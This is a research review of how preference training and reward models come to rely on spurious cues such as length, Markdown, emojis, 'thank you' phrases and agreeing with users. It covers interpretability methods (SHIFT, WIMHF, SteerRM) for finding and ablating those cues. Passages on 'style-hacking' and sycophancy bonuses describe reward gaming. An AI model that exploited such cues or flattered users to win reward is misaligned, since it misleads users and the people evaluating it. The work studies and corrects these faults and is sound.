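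### Why labels cannot identify a spurious cue

A model trained on the Chatbot Arena votes can learn that validating responses win more often, but not why, because the votes don't record whether a voter rewarded a correct confirmation or enjoyed being told they were right. When quality and a cue predict the same choices, the labels fit both explanations.

One response is to treat every simple correlation as suspect, as Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for language understanding in *Competency Problems*. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it also appears in sarcasm and after "not". They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature by itself carries information about the label.

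They then show how bias in collecting the data breaks this condition. Suppose that whoever assembles the reviews rejects a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draws another. Among the examples kept, a review with the word is positive with probability 1 / (2 − r). This is 0.5 without bias and 0.56 when r is 0.2. Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the figure at 0.56, but makes the bias easier to detect. If p is the observed share of positive labels among n examples with the word, the test statistic is

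z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

A word with p = 0.52 gives z = 0.4 in 100 examples, which is indistinguishable from chance, but z = 4 in 10,000 examples, which is strong evidence of a deviation. Gardner and colleagues found such deviations for very many words in SNLI, including common ones like "for" and "to".

The same test could rank the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how reliably they predict human choices, but it wouldn't show which of them are spurious. Gardner and colleagues can call every detected correlation spurious only because they assume that no single feature should be informative. That assumption doesn't hold for preference data, because some features should affect the choice on their own. For example, a response with an invented citation should lose more often whatever else it contains.

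*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which preference training comes to rely on a spurious cue. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on those conditions to choose better corrective data. Both papers study direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When scores are weighted sums of features, its loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, so the analysis also applies to a simple reward model.

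In the simplest case, each response has one number for quality and one for the cue. Let c be the chosen response's quality minus the rejected one's, let s be the same difference for the cue, and let E stand for the average over all pairs. As long as differences in score stay small, training gives the cue the weight

w = 2 · (E[c²]E[s] − E[cs]E[c]) / (E[c²]E[s²] − E[cs]²)

Mean bias and leakage in the data can each make this weight differ from zero. Mean bias means that chosen responses have more of the cue on average (E[s] ≠ 0). Leakage means that the cue tends to go together with quality (E[cs] ≠ 0). For example, if E[c²] = E[s²] = 1, E[cs] = 0.5, E[c] = 0.4 and E[s] = 0.3, the cue's weight is about +0.27. If E[s] is 0 instead, the weight is about −0.53, so the model penalises a cue that was equally common in chosen and rejected responses.

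The weight is zero when E[s] is 0.2, the advantage the cue would have only through its link with quality. That would happen if people chose on quality alone and the model could measure quality directly. A real reward model has only imperfect signs of quality, so it can give weight to length or formatting as additional signs.

Every quantity in the formula describes the source of the data, so more pairs from that source don't remove the reliance. The formula also treats the two properties alike, since swapping c and s gives the weight on quality, so it can't show which one is spurious. Moya and colleagues draw that distinction by assuming that people's preferences would not change if someone altered only the spurious property. Checking this assumption requires an intervention, such as a matched pair, and a person's judgement of the result.

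Their hotel experiment shows how this reliance can reduce accuracy. A language model learned to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age were only correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on new pairs from the same source, but only 64% when the researchers reversed the correlation. They then added ties to the training data. These were pairs of about equally good hotels with very different irrelevant details and a randomly chosen winner. Accuracy on the reversed data rose to 87%, and accuracy on the original kind of data did not fall.

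Ties work because someone has already judged the two options equally good. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, one participant accepts that the method can't improve on the judgement used to pick the ties. *Selective Tie Learning* saves some effort by choosing the ties on which the model's two scores differ most, which requires no list of spurious features. But its pool of ties comes from a known edit, such as deleting every emoji from a response, so someone must have suspected emojis first. If a feature dictionary could suggest which features to suspect, methods like this could then train the model to rely on them less.

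### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal spurious cues that users don't already know about. They used image classifiers, including ones that estimated age from hand X-rays or identified dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. They kept the models that had clearly learned this signal, meaning that adding it to other images made them switch to that class more than 85% of the time. They compared these with normal models, which switched less than 10% of the time.

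They then applied three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution marks the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. Concept activation measures how strongly the prediction depends on a concept the user specifies with examples. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most affected the prediction. When the user knew what to look for, the first two could detect the tag and the stripes, but they did worse on the blur. None of the three reliably distinguished the defective models from the normal ones when the user didn't know what to look for. Feature attribution also flagged signals that a model did not use.

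In a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, participants saw explanations of a dog-breed classifier and rated whether they would recommend using it. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. No type of explanation helped the unwarned group detect that the classifier relied on such signals. In the warned group, only concept activation explanations helped, and only when the signals were visible.

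*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part. It argues that some explanations of this kind may be effective for detecting unknown signals, and it proposes a way to compare types of explanation on that task. But its score measures only the explanations, and the study with people suggests that readers can fail to recognise evidence that an explanation contains.

Feature dictionaries could help more than these explanations because an SAE produces its list of features before anyone has a suspicion. Concept activation needs the user to name the concept, and attribution shows which parts of the input affected the output but not which property of them mattered. A feature labeled "Bulleted lists" with a large positive weight is easier to interpret than a highlighted region, though the reader has to pick it out among thousands of features, many with imperfect labels. The experiment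 by Adebayo and colleagues doesn't settle whether the advantage outweighs this difficulty, but its design would suit the question well. Researchers would plant a cue in the preference data and give reviewers the features without telling them what to look for.

### Leakage in models with named concepts

Like SARM, concept bottleneck models make predictions from the same features used to explain them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues had a network identify a bird's species only from named concepts such as wing colour. A reader would expect the final prediction to use only what the names describe.

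That expectation can fail, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For every other digit both answers are no, so the concepts should be useless. The model still did better than chance on those digits because its concepts were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, and small differences between low probabilities carried information about which digit it was. This is leakage in the concept bottleneck sense, where a named concept carries information beyond what its name describes. Leakage in preference training is a different process, in which a cue gains weight because it accompanies quality.

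SARM has more room for concept leakage than the digit model because its score depends on up to 192 continuous activations. Several features labelled as advice or guidance could together encode length. Setting the weight of a feature labelled as length to zero would then remove only part of length's effect on the score.

### Removing a shortcut by judging features

The most encouraging precedent is from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), who introduced a procedure called SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession fitted the labels equally well. On balanced data, where gender no longer predicted profession, the classifier identified the profession only about 62% of the time and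 mostly followed gender.

SHIFT first finds the SAE features that most affect the classifier's output, several dozen in this case. A person then reads texts that activate each feature and decides whether the feature is relevant to profession. Ablating the features judged irrelevant raised accuracy on profession to about 88%. Retraining the classifier on the altered activations, still with the biased data, raised accuracy to about 93%, level with a classifier trained on balanced data.

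Human judgement supplied the information the labels lacked, without any additional labelled biographies. This is strong evidence that people can use features to remove a shortcut under favourable conditions. Gender is easy to recognise in a biography because pronouns and first names reveal it, whereas no particular word shows that a response is too long. Gender is also irrelevant to a nurse's profession in every biography, while agreeing with a user is sometimes right. A person following SHIFT judges whether each feature is relevant, which in principle doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance, but the researchers had planted this shortcut themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether someone with no suspicion would have found it.

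Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned the procedure into an automatic test in *SAEBench*, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. The test trains a classifier on biased data, ablates a fixed number of features and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns:

score = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − biased accuracy)

If the biased accuracy were 62%, and accuracy were 80% after ablation and 93% with balanced training, the score would be 18/31, or about 0.58. A score of 1 would mean complete recovery, and the dictionaries in the benchmark generally scored well below that.

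The test chooses features with a probe trained on labels for the spurious concept, to avoid needing human readers. It therefore measures whether a dictionary stores gender separately enough for someone to remove it once they know that gender is the problem. A high score doesn't show whether a reviewer would have noticed the problem from the feature descriptions.

### Predictions for reward models built on features

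Reward models with a sparse layer should learn the familiar spurious cues about as readily as other reward models. They train on the same choices with the same loss, and a small imbalance in the data can make a model rely heavily on a cue. Features for lists, bold text or agreement should therefore have positive weights in many of these models. Finding such a feature would confirm that the method can reveal a known problem. Finding a cue that nobody had already identified, or a planted one that reviewers found without a hint, would be stronger evidence that the method helps people catch spurious cues.

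Reviewers will probably find formatting cues more easily than length or tone. Markdown and emojis appear at particular places in a text, so they are likely to have recognisable features and to stand out in the examples. Length is a property of the whole response. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the explanation methods they tested were less effective when the spurious cue was a blurred background than when it was a distinct tag or stripes.

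Many suspicious-looking features will probably turn out to be partly legitimate, as agreement did in the Chatbot Arena votes. A reviewer who removed all of them would damage good judgements, as some length corrections did.

Leakage should make the named features understate how much a reward model relies on a cue. If so, matched pairs that differ only in the cue will show a larger effect than the cue feature's own contribution, and some of the effect will remain when that feature's weight is set to zero.

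Ablation should work best when the layers below the ablated features are frozen. In SHIFT, the language model stayed frozen, so retraining the classifier could not rebuild the gender features. SARM's lower layers, by contrast, are trained on the preference pairs. If developers remove a length feature and then continue training on the same data, the labels will still favor longer responses, and the model can learn to encode length in other features with harmless names.

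## Exploratory studies: which cues sparse features turn up

Several groups have searched reward models and preference data without a fixed list of cues, unlike SteerRM, which starts from a known bias towards Markdown. They found familiar cues, such as formatting and agreement with the user, and some that few people would have thought to test, such as a penalty for web addresses.

### Searching a preference model

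In an early search posted on the forum LessWrong, the author examined a public reward model with about 7 billion parameters, based on GPT-J, an older open language model, and trained on most of HH-RLHF. The author used SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six of the model's layers and looked for features whose removal changed the score.

Testing every feature directly would mean setting each one to zero and rescoring the responses, 32,000 times for each layer. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects together. If zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and ∂r/∂zᵢ is the rate at which the score r changes with that activation, then

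effect of removing feature i ≈ −zᵢ · ∂r/∂zᵢ

One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives this rate for every feature. The formula assumes that the score changes linearly as the activation falls to zero. To allow for some curvature, the author averaged the rate over four steps along the way. The author then ablated only the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate all 32,000.

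To work out what a feature responded to, the author read the texts where removing it had the largest effect. The author then wrote short answers to simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and scored them with and without the feature.

| What the features respond to | Effect on the score | Result of ablating them |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Scored below a joke, even where it was the intended answer | Closed part of the gap |
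| Repeated text | Lowered the score | Two features together closed most of the gap in one example, but not across examples |
| Web addresses | An invented address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris | A gap remained after removing the five strongest features |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Raised the score of a correct answer | Four features together closed the gap for some wordings only |
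| Telling users they are right and the assistant is wrong | Raised the score considerably | Three features together closed part of the gap |

The bonus for "Thank you. No problem!" is clearly spurious, since the phrase adds nothing to an answer about Paris. The bonus for giving in to the user is also a fault, because the assistant's original answer in these tests was correct. The author also considers the penalty on web addresses a fault, but this is less clear, because language models often invent addresses, and an invented address can mislead a reader more than an irrelevant fact does. The search also found features that a reward model ought to have, such as those for staying on topic and for correct grammar.

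After a couple of hours, the author still couldn't fully explain the differences in score. One likely reason is feature splitting. The model had separate features for "://", for the slash after ".com" and for other parts of an address, and a search can miss some of them. The SAE's reconstruction error may have hidden another part of the effect. The handwritten answers also differed in ways the author hadn't intended, and some of the "I don't know" answers scored differently only because of their punctuation. The ablations show that these features account for part of each effect, but a reviewer who relied on them would underestimate how much the model responds to the cue.

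It is also unclear whether the cues matter for ordinary responses. One commenter counted phrases in HH-RLHF and found that the counts largely explain the model's preferences, though many training pairs go against them. The commenter suggested that the model may behave more sensibly on the kinds of responses it was trained on and fail only on odd, handwritten ones. The author agreed that this probably applies to the thank-you bonus. As far as the author knew, assistants in the data say "My pleasure" after a user thanks them, but never write both the thanks and the reply themselves.

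### Reading features or reading examples

Another commenter asked whether the SAEs were needed. A researcher could read high-scoring responses, notice that many are long or contain "thank you", and then test whether lengthening an answer or adding "thank you" raises its score. The commenter said AI laboratories already do this and have found strong cues that way, including length.

The author had not run this comparison and expected little from the method, in its existing form, as an unprompted search over a large dataset. The author instead defended features as an aid to careful testing. Someone who shortens a response to test the effect of length may also delete its final full stop without noticing, and a list of the features that changed would reveal the deletion. That is a good argument for using features to confirm a suspected cue, but whether they help people discover one remains open.

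Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a version of the missing comparison on ordinary text. They took 990 documents from the Pile, a large text collection, and added ten generated ones with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules explained in slang. They recovered the planted combinations by looking for pairs of SAE features that had dissimilar labels but occurred together much more often than chance. A language model that read the same documents and listed up to ten correlations found the combinations only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the documents.

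They also found an unplanned cue in the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. Mathematics prompts in a particular format led the model to write "I hope it is correct", a phrase few people would have thought to search for.

These results favour features for finding rare combinations in a large collection of text. But the language model had to read about a thousand documents at once, which is harder than comparing a few high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, and the researchers mostly used an inexpensive model from 2025. The experiment also didn't involve a reward model. The SAE method returns a long list of feature pairs, and a person still has to decide which ones are interesting.

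### Features of the preference data

Movva and colleagues searched the preference data itself with WIMHF (*What's in My Human Feedback?*), a method that fits a small SAE to the differences between paired responses. They fitted a separate SAE to each of seven datasets. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of some property and negative if response B does. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness may dominate preferences on such questions and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

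For each feature, a language model generates five descriptions. To test a description, a second model scores 300 held-out pairs on which the feature is active, giving +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these scores and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep the best of the five descriptions, but only if its fidelity is statistically significant after correcting for the number of features.

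This test is useful but lenient. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature's values. The average fidelity was 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed. The SAE clearly helped, since only about 5 of 32 components passed when Movva and colleagues replaced it with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing data along a few directions.

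They then estimate how each feature affects people's choices with a logistic regression:

P(people choose A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The coefficient β is converted into a change in win rate, which is how much more or less often people are predicted to choose a response when it has the feature and the two responses are equally long. The table gives examples. LMArena is the site also known as Chatbot Arena, and PRISM is a set of conversations about values and controversial topics.

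| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Narrative prose instead of lists | −48% | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
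| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Closing question such as "Anything else?" | +8% | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Mentions children | +8% | 6% |

The formatting results repeat what earlier studies found by testing for formatting directly. Movva and colleagues entered length into the regression by hand as a control, so the method did not have to discover it. They note that features related to length do emerge without this control.

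The results for HH-RLHF partly match those of the LessWrong study, whose reward model learned from the same data. People tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty, which fits that model's penalty on "I don't know". The estimate for responses that fail to acknowledge a user's thanks was −5%, which fits its thank-you bonus, although this feature appeared in only 4% of pairs. But the list has no feature for web addresses or for agreeing with the user, even though Sharma and colleagues had found agreement among the most predictive properties in HH-RLHF. Each of the two searches missed something that other researchers had found.

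The sustainability feature shows why a feature and its effect need interpretation. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs in Community Alignment, they found that the rejected responses had usually brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got advice about renting clothes to protect the environment. The annotators probably weren't objecting to environmentalism itself, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Their choices were reasonable, but a reward model trained on them could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who asked about it.

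### Checks on the features

Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF never used these explanations. A language model compared 5,000 of them with the features active on the same pairs. In 60.4% of cases, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features thus capture much of what annotators noticed. However, the language model ignored direction, so a feature for discussing AI would match both an annotator who liked the discussion and one who disliked it. The check is also least informative about spurious cues, since few people would write that they chose a response because it was longer or more flattering.

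Movva and colleagues also recruited three machine-learning researchers to rate 47 of the most predictive features. The raters found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. These ratings show that the descriptions are clear, but the raters didn't check them against the data.

The relabelling experiment is stronger evidence because it changed a reward model's behaviour. In most of the LMArena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied. People nearly always chose the response that complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on the other questions changed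 by no more than the margin of error.

This shows that researchers can use a feature to trace an unwanted preference to the training examples responsible for it, and that changing those examples corrects much of the problem. But refusals use stock phrases that a keyword search could find, and Movva and colleagues didn't report how well such a search would have worked. The refusal feature also differs from most spurious cues because the annotators really did prefer compliance, and the developers objected to that preference itself. With formatting or length, the labels mix a real preference for quality with a preference for the cue, so swapping labels could remove some of both.

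WIMHF's closest competitor is Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses a language model to read individual preference pairs and propose principles that explain the choices, then groups similar principles and ranks them. This automates the commenter's suggestion to read examples. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features or principles from each method on five datasets and tested which ones predicted people's choices with response length held equal. For WIMHF, 43 of 50 were statistically significant, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When both sets were in the same regression, 34 of WIMHF's features and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's principles were significant.

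Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preferences for Markdown and for unsafe responses on LMArena, and tended to produce broad principles such as answering directly with specifics. WIMHF's narrower features are more useful for catching spurious cues, because a developer can do little with the finding that people like direct answers. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, Inverse Constitutional AI had eight significant principles in the joint regression to WIMHF's four. Movva and colleagues conclude that the two methods may be complementary. The comparison counts predictive features of any kind, so it doesn't show which method finds more spurious ones.

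### What the unexplained third could hide

Movva and colleagues tested how much of people's preferences the features capture by using them to predict choices and comparing the result with a reward model trained on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair in which A won above a random pair in which B won, which is 0.5 for guessing. The last column shows the share of the reward model's improvement over guessing that the SAE features achieved.

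| Dataset | Reward model | Text embeddings | SAE features | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| **Average** | **0.766** | **0.703** | **0.672** | **67%** |

An average of 67% from about four active features per pair is impressive, but results vary widely across datasets. On HH-RLHF, the features leave out most of what the reward model learned. About two-thirds of the average gap is between the reward model and the text embeddings, before the SAE is applied, so a better dictionary built on the same embeddings would close only about a third of the gap.

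Movva and colleagues suggest that the gap may partly reflect whether a response is correct for its prompt, which would be legitimate for a reward model to learn. The gap could also reflect spurious cues that depend on the prompt, most obviously sycophancy. Detecting agreement with the user requires knowing what the user said, but the SAE's input is only the two responses. This may be why no feature for agreement appeared on HH-RLHF. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine the prompt with the response, the embeddings' AUC on that dataset rose from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model.

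Rare cues could also go unnoticed, even on LMArena. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues gave a reward model a strong preference for lists by adding biased pairs equal to 0.7% of its training data. A cue that decides so few pairs hardly affects the AUC, and an SAE with 32 features is unlikely to learn one for it. A high share of the gain thus means that the features capture what usually drives people's choices, but a reward model trained on the data could still rely on other cues, and might not rely on the same features.

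### Whether preference optimization favours style

Formatting and tone come up repeatedly in these searches, which raises the question of whether preference training mostly teaches style. To test this in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two versions of the Gemma 2 language model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained a small adapter that could only strengthen or weaken SAE features at one layer. They trained it to make the chosen response more probable, per token, than the rejected one.

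They had a language model sort the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concern ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features concern markup, lists and punctuation. Training increased the share of style features among the active ones by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, and reduced the share of alignment features by 44% and 54%. To see which changes mattered, they switched off the adapter's changes to each group of features and measured the loss, which is lower when the model fits the preferences better.

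| | 2-billion model | 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the training substitutes good presentation for quality, which they call "style-hacking".

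The last row of the table weakens this conclusion for the larger model. A new adapter without access to style features fitted the preferences almost as well as the original. Other features could largely replace style, so removing a cue and retraining on the same labels may achieve little. Without style features, the larger model's TruthfulQA score rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8, and the smaller model's rose from 56.1 to 60.1.

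Some of the emphasis on style may also reflect ArmoRM's own bias, because ArmoRM supplied the preference labels and strongly favoured bold text in *From Lists to Emojis*. The adapters also made the models write much worse. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Ordinary preference training doesn't cause such a drop, so the adapter may have exploited style in ways that ordinary training would not. Finally, the automatic sorting agreed only moderately with human labels.

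In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reached a different result on formatting. Like Ferrao and colleagues, they used Gemma 2 and the UltraFeedback prompts and responses. They ranked SAE features by how much more often they were active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, then had a language model categorize the 50 features at each end of the ranking. Of the 50 most associated with chosen responses, 28 concerned the flow of conversation, such as asking for clarification or introducing an explanation, compared with 15 of 50 randomly selected features. Only five concerned structure, about the same as in the random sample.

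Both papers found that features about how something is said outweigh those about its subject matter, but they differ on whether formatting is the main part of this, which may be due to how they measured it. Wedgwood and colleagues counted the share of tokens on which a feature is active, which gives more weight to features for common words than to those for an occasional heading or bullet. They also put grammatical words in a separate category, while Ferrao and colleagues counted punctuation as style. Since nobody systematically checked the labels in *DSPA* by hand, neither result settles which stylistic cues matter most.

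### From a candidate to a cause

The features in these studies are candidates for spurious cues, and their labels may describe only the texts the researchers used. In a small early study of reward-trained Pythia models, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues collected feature activations on film reviews and asked GPT-4 to describe 50 features from each model. In the original model, which had no special training on films, 13 of the 50 descriptions concerned sentiment about films, which the researchers considered highly implausible. A feature that responds to any negative opinion looks like one for negative film reviews if every example is a film review.

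A feature's label can also be accurate while the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. The clearest case is the symbolic-mathematics feature that Nagilla and colleagues found, which may only have reflected whether an attempt was finished. The high-reward attempts ended in a boxed answer more often and were much longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453 for the low-reward attempts.

Their selection procedure made the features look more convincing. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. They then kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and projected them onto a map, which raised the score to 0.79. Much of this increase came from selecting features on the same examples they used to measure separation. As a check,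 they repeated the procedure with a published SAE trained on ordinary text. None of its features passed the selection threshold, and the 50 that differed most between the groups gave a score of only 0.02.

The same risk exists whenever someone searches thousands of features for the ones that best separate chosen from rejected responses. Testing the selected features on new pairs guards against chance patterns. WIMHF's regression largely does the same by using many pairs and correcting for the number of tests. But testing on new pairs doesn't guard against confounding, since a boxed answer will accompany good mathematics in those pairs too. Comparing the features with a few simple measures, such as length and the presence of a boxed answer, is an easy way to detect confounding, and Nagilla and colleagues deserve credit for reporting this comparison.

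Editing responses tests candidate cues more directly, and the results suggest that many plausible ones fail. In *RewardExplainer*, which did not use SAEs, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model had scored one response above another. They then tested each explanation by adding the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the explanations passed both tests. Smaller models trained on the results of such tests produced explanations that passed 38% to 48% of the time.

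Poor edits may explain some of the failures, and a feature estimated from thousands of pairs should be more reliable than a guess about one pair. Still, GPT-4o's explanations were plausible accounts of real differences between the responses, much like the descriptions that language models write for SAE features. Nobody has reported the same two-way test for a full list of SAE features, so the share that would pass is unknown. The LessWrong study tested only a handful of features by editing responses, and not all of the edits had the expected effect. Features that seemed to respond to film titles and famous names had ranked as important, but the author couldn't change the score by editing names. The author now suspects that these features belong to a group that responds to items in a list.

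Movva and colleagues likewise describe their features as correlates of people's choices rather than causes. They add that a reward model can still learn from a correlate, so a feature may be worth testing on the model even if it played no part in the annotators' decisions.

The length of a feature list also depends on the researchers' choices. The LessWrong study used only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000, so it could easily have missed cues that matter mainly in close comparisons. When Movva and colleagues increased the number of features in WIMHF's dictionary from 32 to 128, the number of distinct, adequately described features in Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72. The larger dictionaries didn't predict people's choices any better on average, which was a reason to prefer the shorter list. But the 48 additional features could include a spurious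 cue, so a cue's absence from the shorter list is only weak evidence that it's absent from the data.

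## Controlled experiments with formatting, politeness and other known cues

A feature found by a search is only a candidate, so researchers need firmer evidence of what it responds to. They can get it by controlling the cue themselves with matched pairs, as Sun and colleagues do in SteerRM, their method for ablating a reward model's Markdown features.

### Finding Markdown features with matched pairs

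Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 1,000 questions with Markdown answers and then strip the markup from each answer without changing the wording. They discarded near-duplicates and pairs with leftover markup, and kept 500 pairs, 125 each on chat, reasoning, mathematics and code. They checked 50 pairs by hand and found that the plain versions preserved the original content.

They ran both versions of each answer through a reward model and through Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs with 131,072 features for each layer of Llama 3.1. For every feature, they took its average activation over the tokens of the Markdown version and subtracted its average over the plain version. Write μⱼ for the mean of this difference across the 500 pairs, which they call strength, and σⱼ² for its variance, which measures (in)stability. Each feature then gets a score:

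scoreⱼ = μ̄ⱼ / (σ̄ⱼ + ε)

The bars mark values rescaled to between 0 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with a rescaled strength of 0.6 and variation of 0.2 scores about 3, while one with 0.8 for both scores about 1, even though it reacts more strongly on average. The formula gives higher scores to features that react by a similar amount in every pair, so a feature for tables could score poorly because most answers contain no table.

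Among features that are more active on Markdown, SteerRM keeps the ten highest-scoring across layers 0 to 9. The selection doesn't use the reward, so it can include a feature that detects Markdown but hardly affects the reward. The LessWrong search instead ranked features by their estimated effect on the reward.

SteerRM ablates the selected features each time the reward model scores a new response, and the rest of the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction. This needs no training, and scoring takes about 10% to 15% more compute.

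Sun and colleagues stop at layer 9 because the SAEs' reconstruction errors grow by orders of magnitude above it. They attribute this to preference training, which they think changes the later layers most. But they also report that the errors on a reward model closely match those on the original Llama model, which fits poorly with that explanation. The limit matters little for Markdown, because most of the 100 leading candidates are in layers 1 to 3, as expected for a cue made of visible symbols. Flattery depends on what the user said and on the meaning of the reply, so its features may well lie in layers that these SAEs reconstruct poorly.

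### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

Sun and colleagues tested the ablation on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong response. Both responses come in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

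In the three Normal comparisons, both responses have the same style. In the three Easy ones, the correct response has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that scores elaborate responses higher is more likely to choose correctly. In the three Hard ones, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on all three types.

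Liu, Yao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48, a version with one wrong word at 4.47, and the wrong version with a longer ending at 4.66. The most accurate reward model they tested was right on 89.0% of Easy comparisons, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Hard accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of formatting, because the styles also differ in length. Correct chat responses average 40 tokens in the short style, 351 in detailed plain text and 423 in detailed Markdown. The gap between the two detailed styles is larger in the safety questions, where correct responses average 172 tokens in plain text and 385 with Markdown, although the plain versions were supposed to keep the same content.

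### What the ablation changed

The table gives averages over the six Llama-based reward models that Sun and colleagues tested. The last row shows their comparison method, which uses no SAE.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| Ten Markdown features ablated | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 69.9% |
| Fixed vector subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 51.5% |

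Ablating the features raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on average, with gains of 3.4 to 10.3 for individual models. Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 points, as expected, because the reward models lost a cue that had pointed to the right answer. Normal accuracy fell by only about one point, so the reward models kept most of their ability to judge content. A Gemma-based reward model showed the same pattern, with Hard accuracy rising from 39.1% to 44.8% and Normal accuracy nearly unchanged.

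This is good evidence that ablating a few features can weaken a known cue, since the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from about 42 points to about 30 while overall accuracy hardly changed. But most of the gap remained. Some of it probably reflects length, which the ablation didn't target, and some may reflect Markdown features outside the top ten. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of ablated features on one model from 5 to 50, the three accuracies moved closer together, which suggests that ten features don't capture the whole cue.

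Two more measurements would have made the result easier to interpret. The first is how much ablation shrinks the score gap between the Markdown and plain versions in the matched pairs. This would test reliance on formatting directly, but the reported results are all accuracies on RM-Bench. The second is accuracy when the activations pass through the SAEs with nothing ablated. Reconstruction alone shifts the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, depending on the layer, so it could account for part of the change in accuracy.

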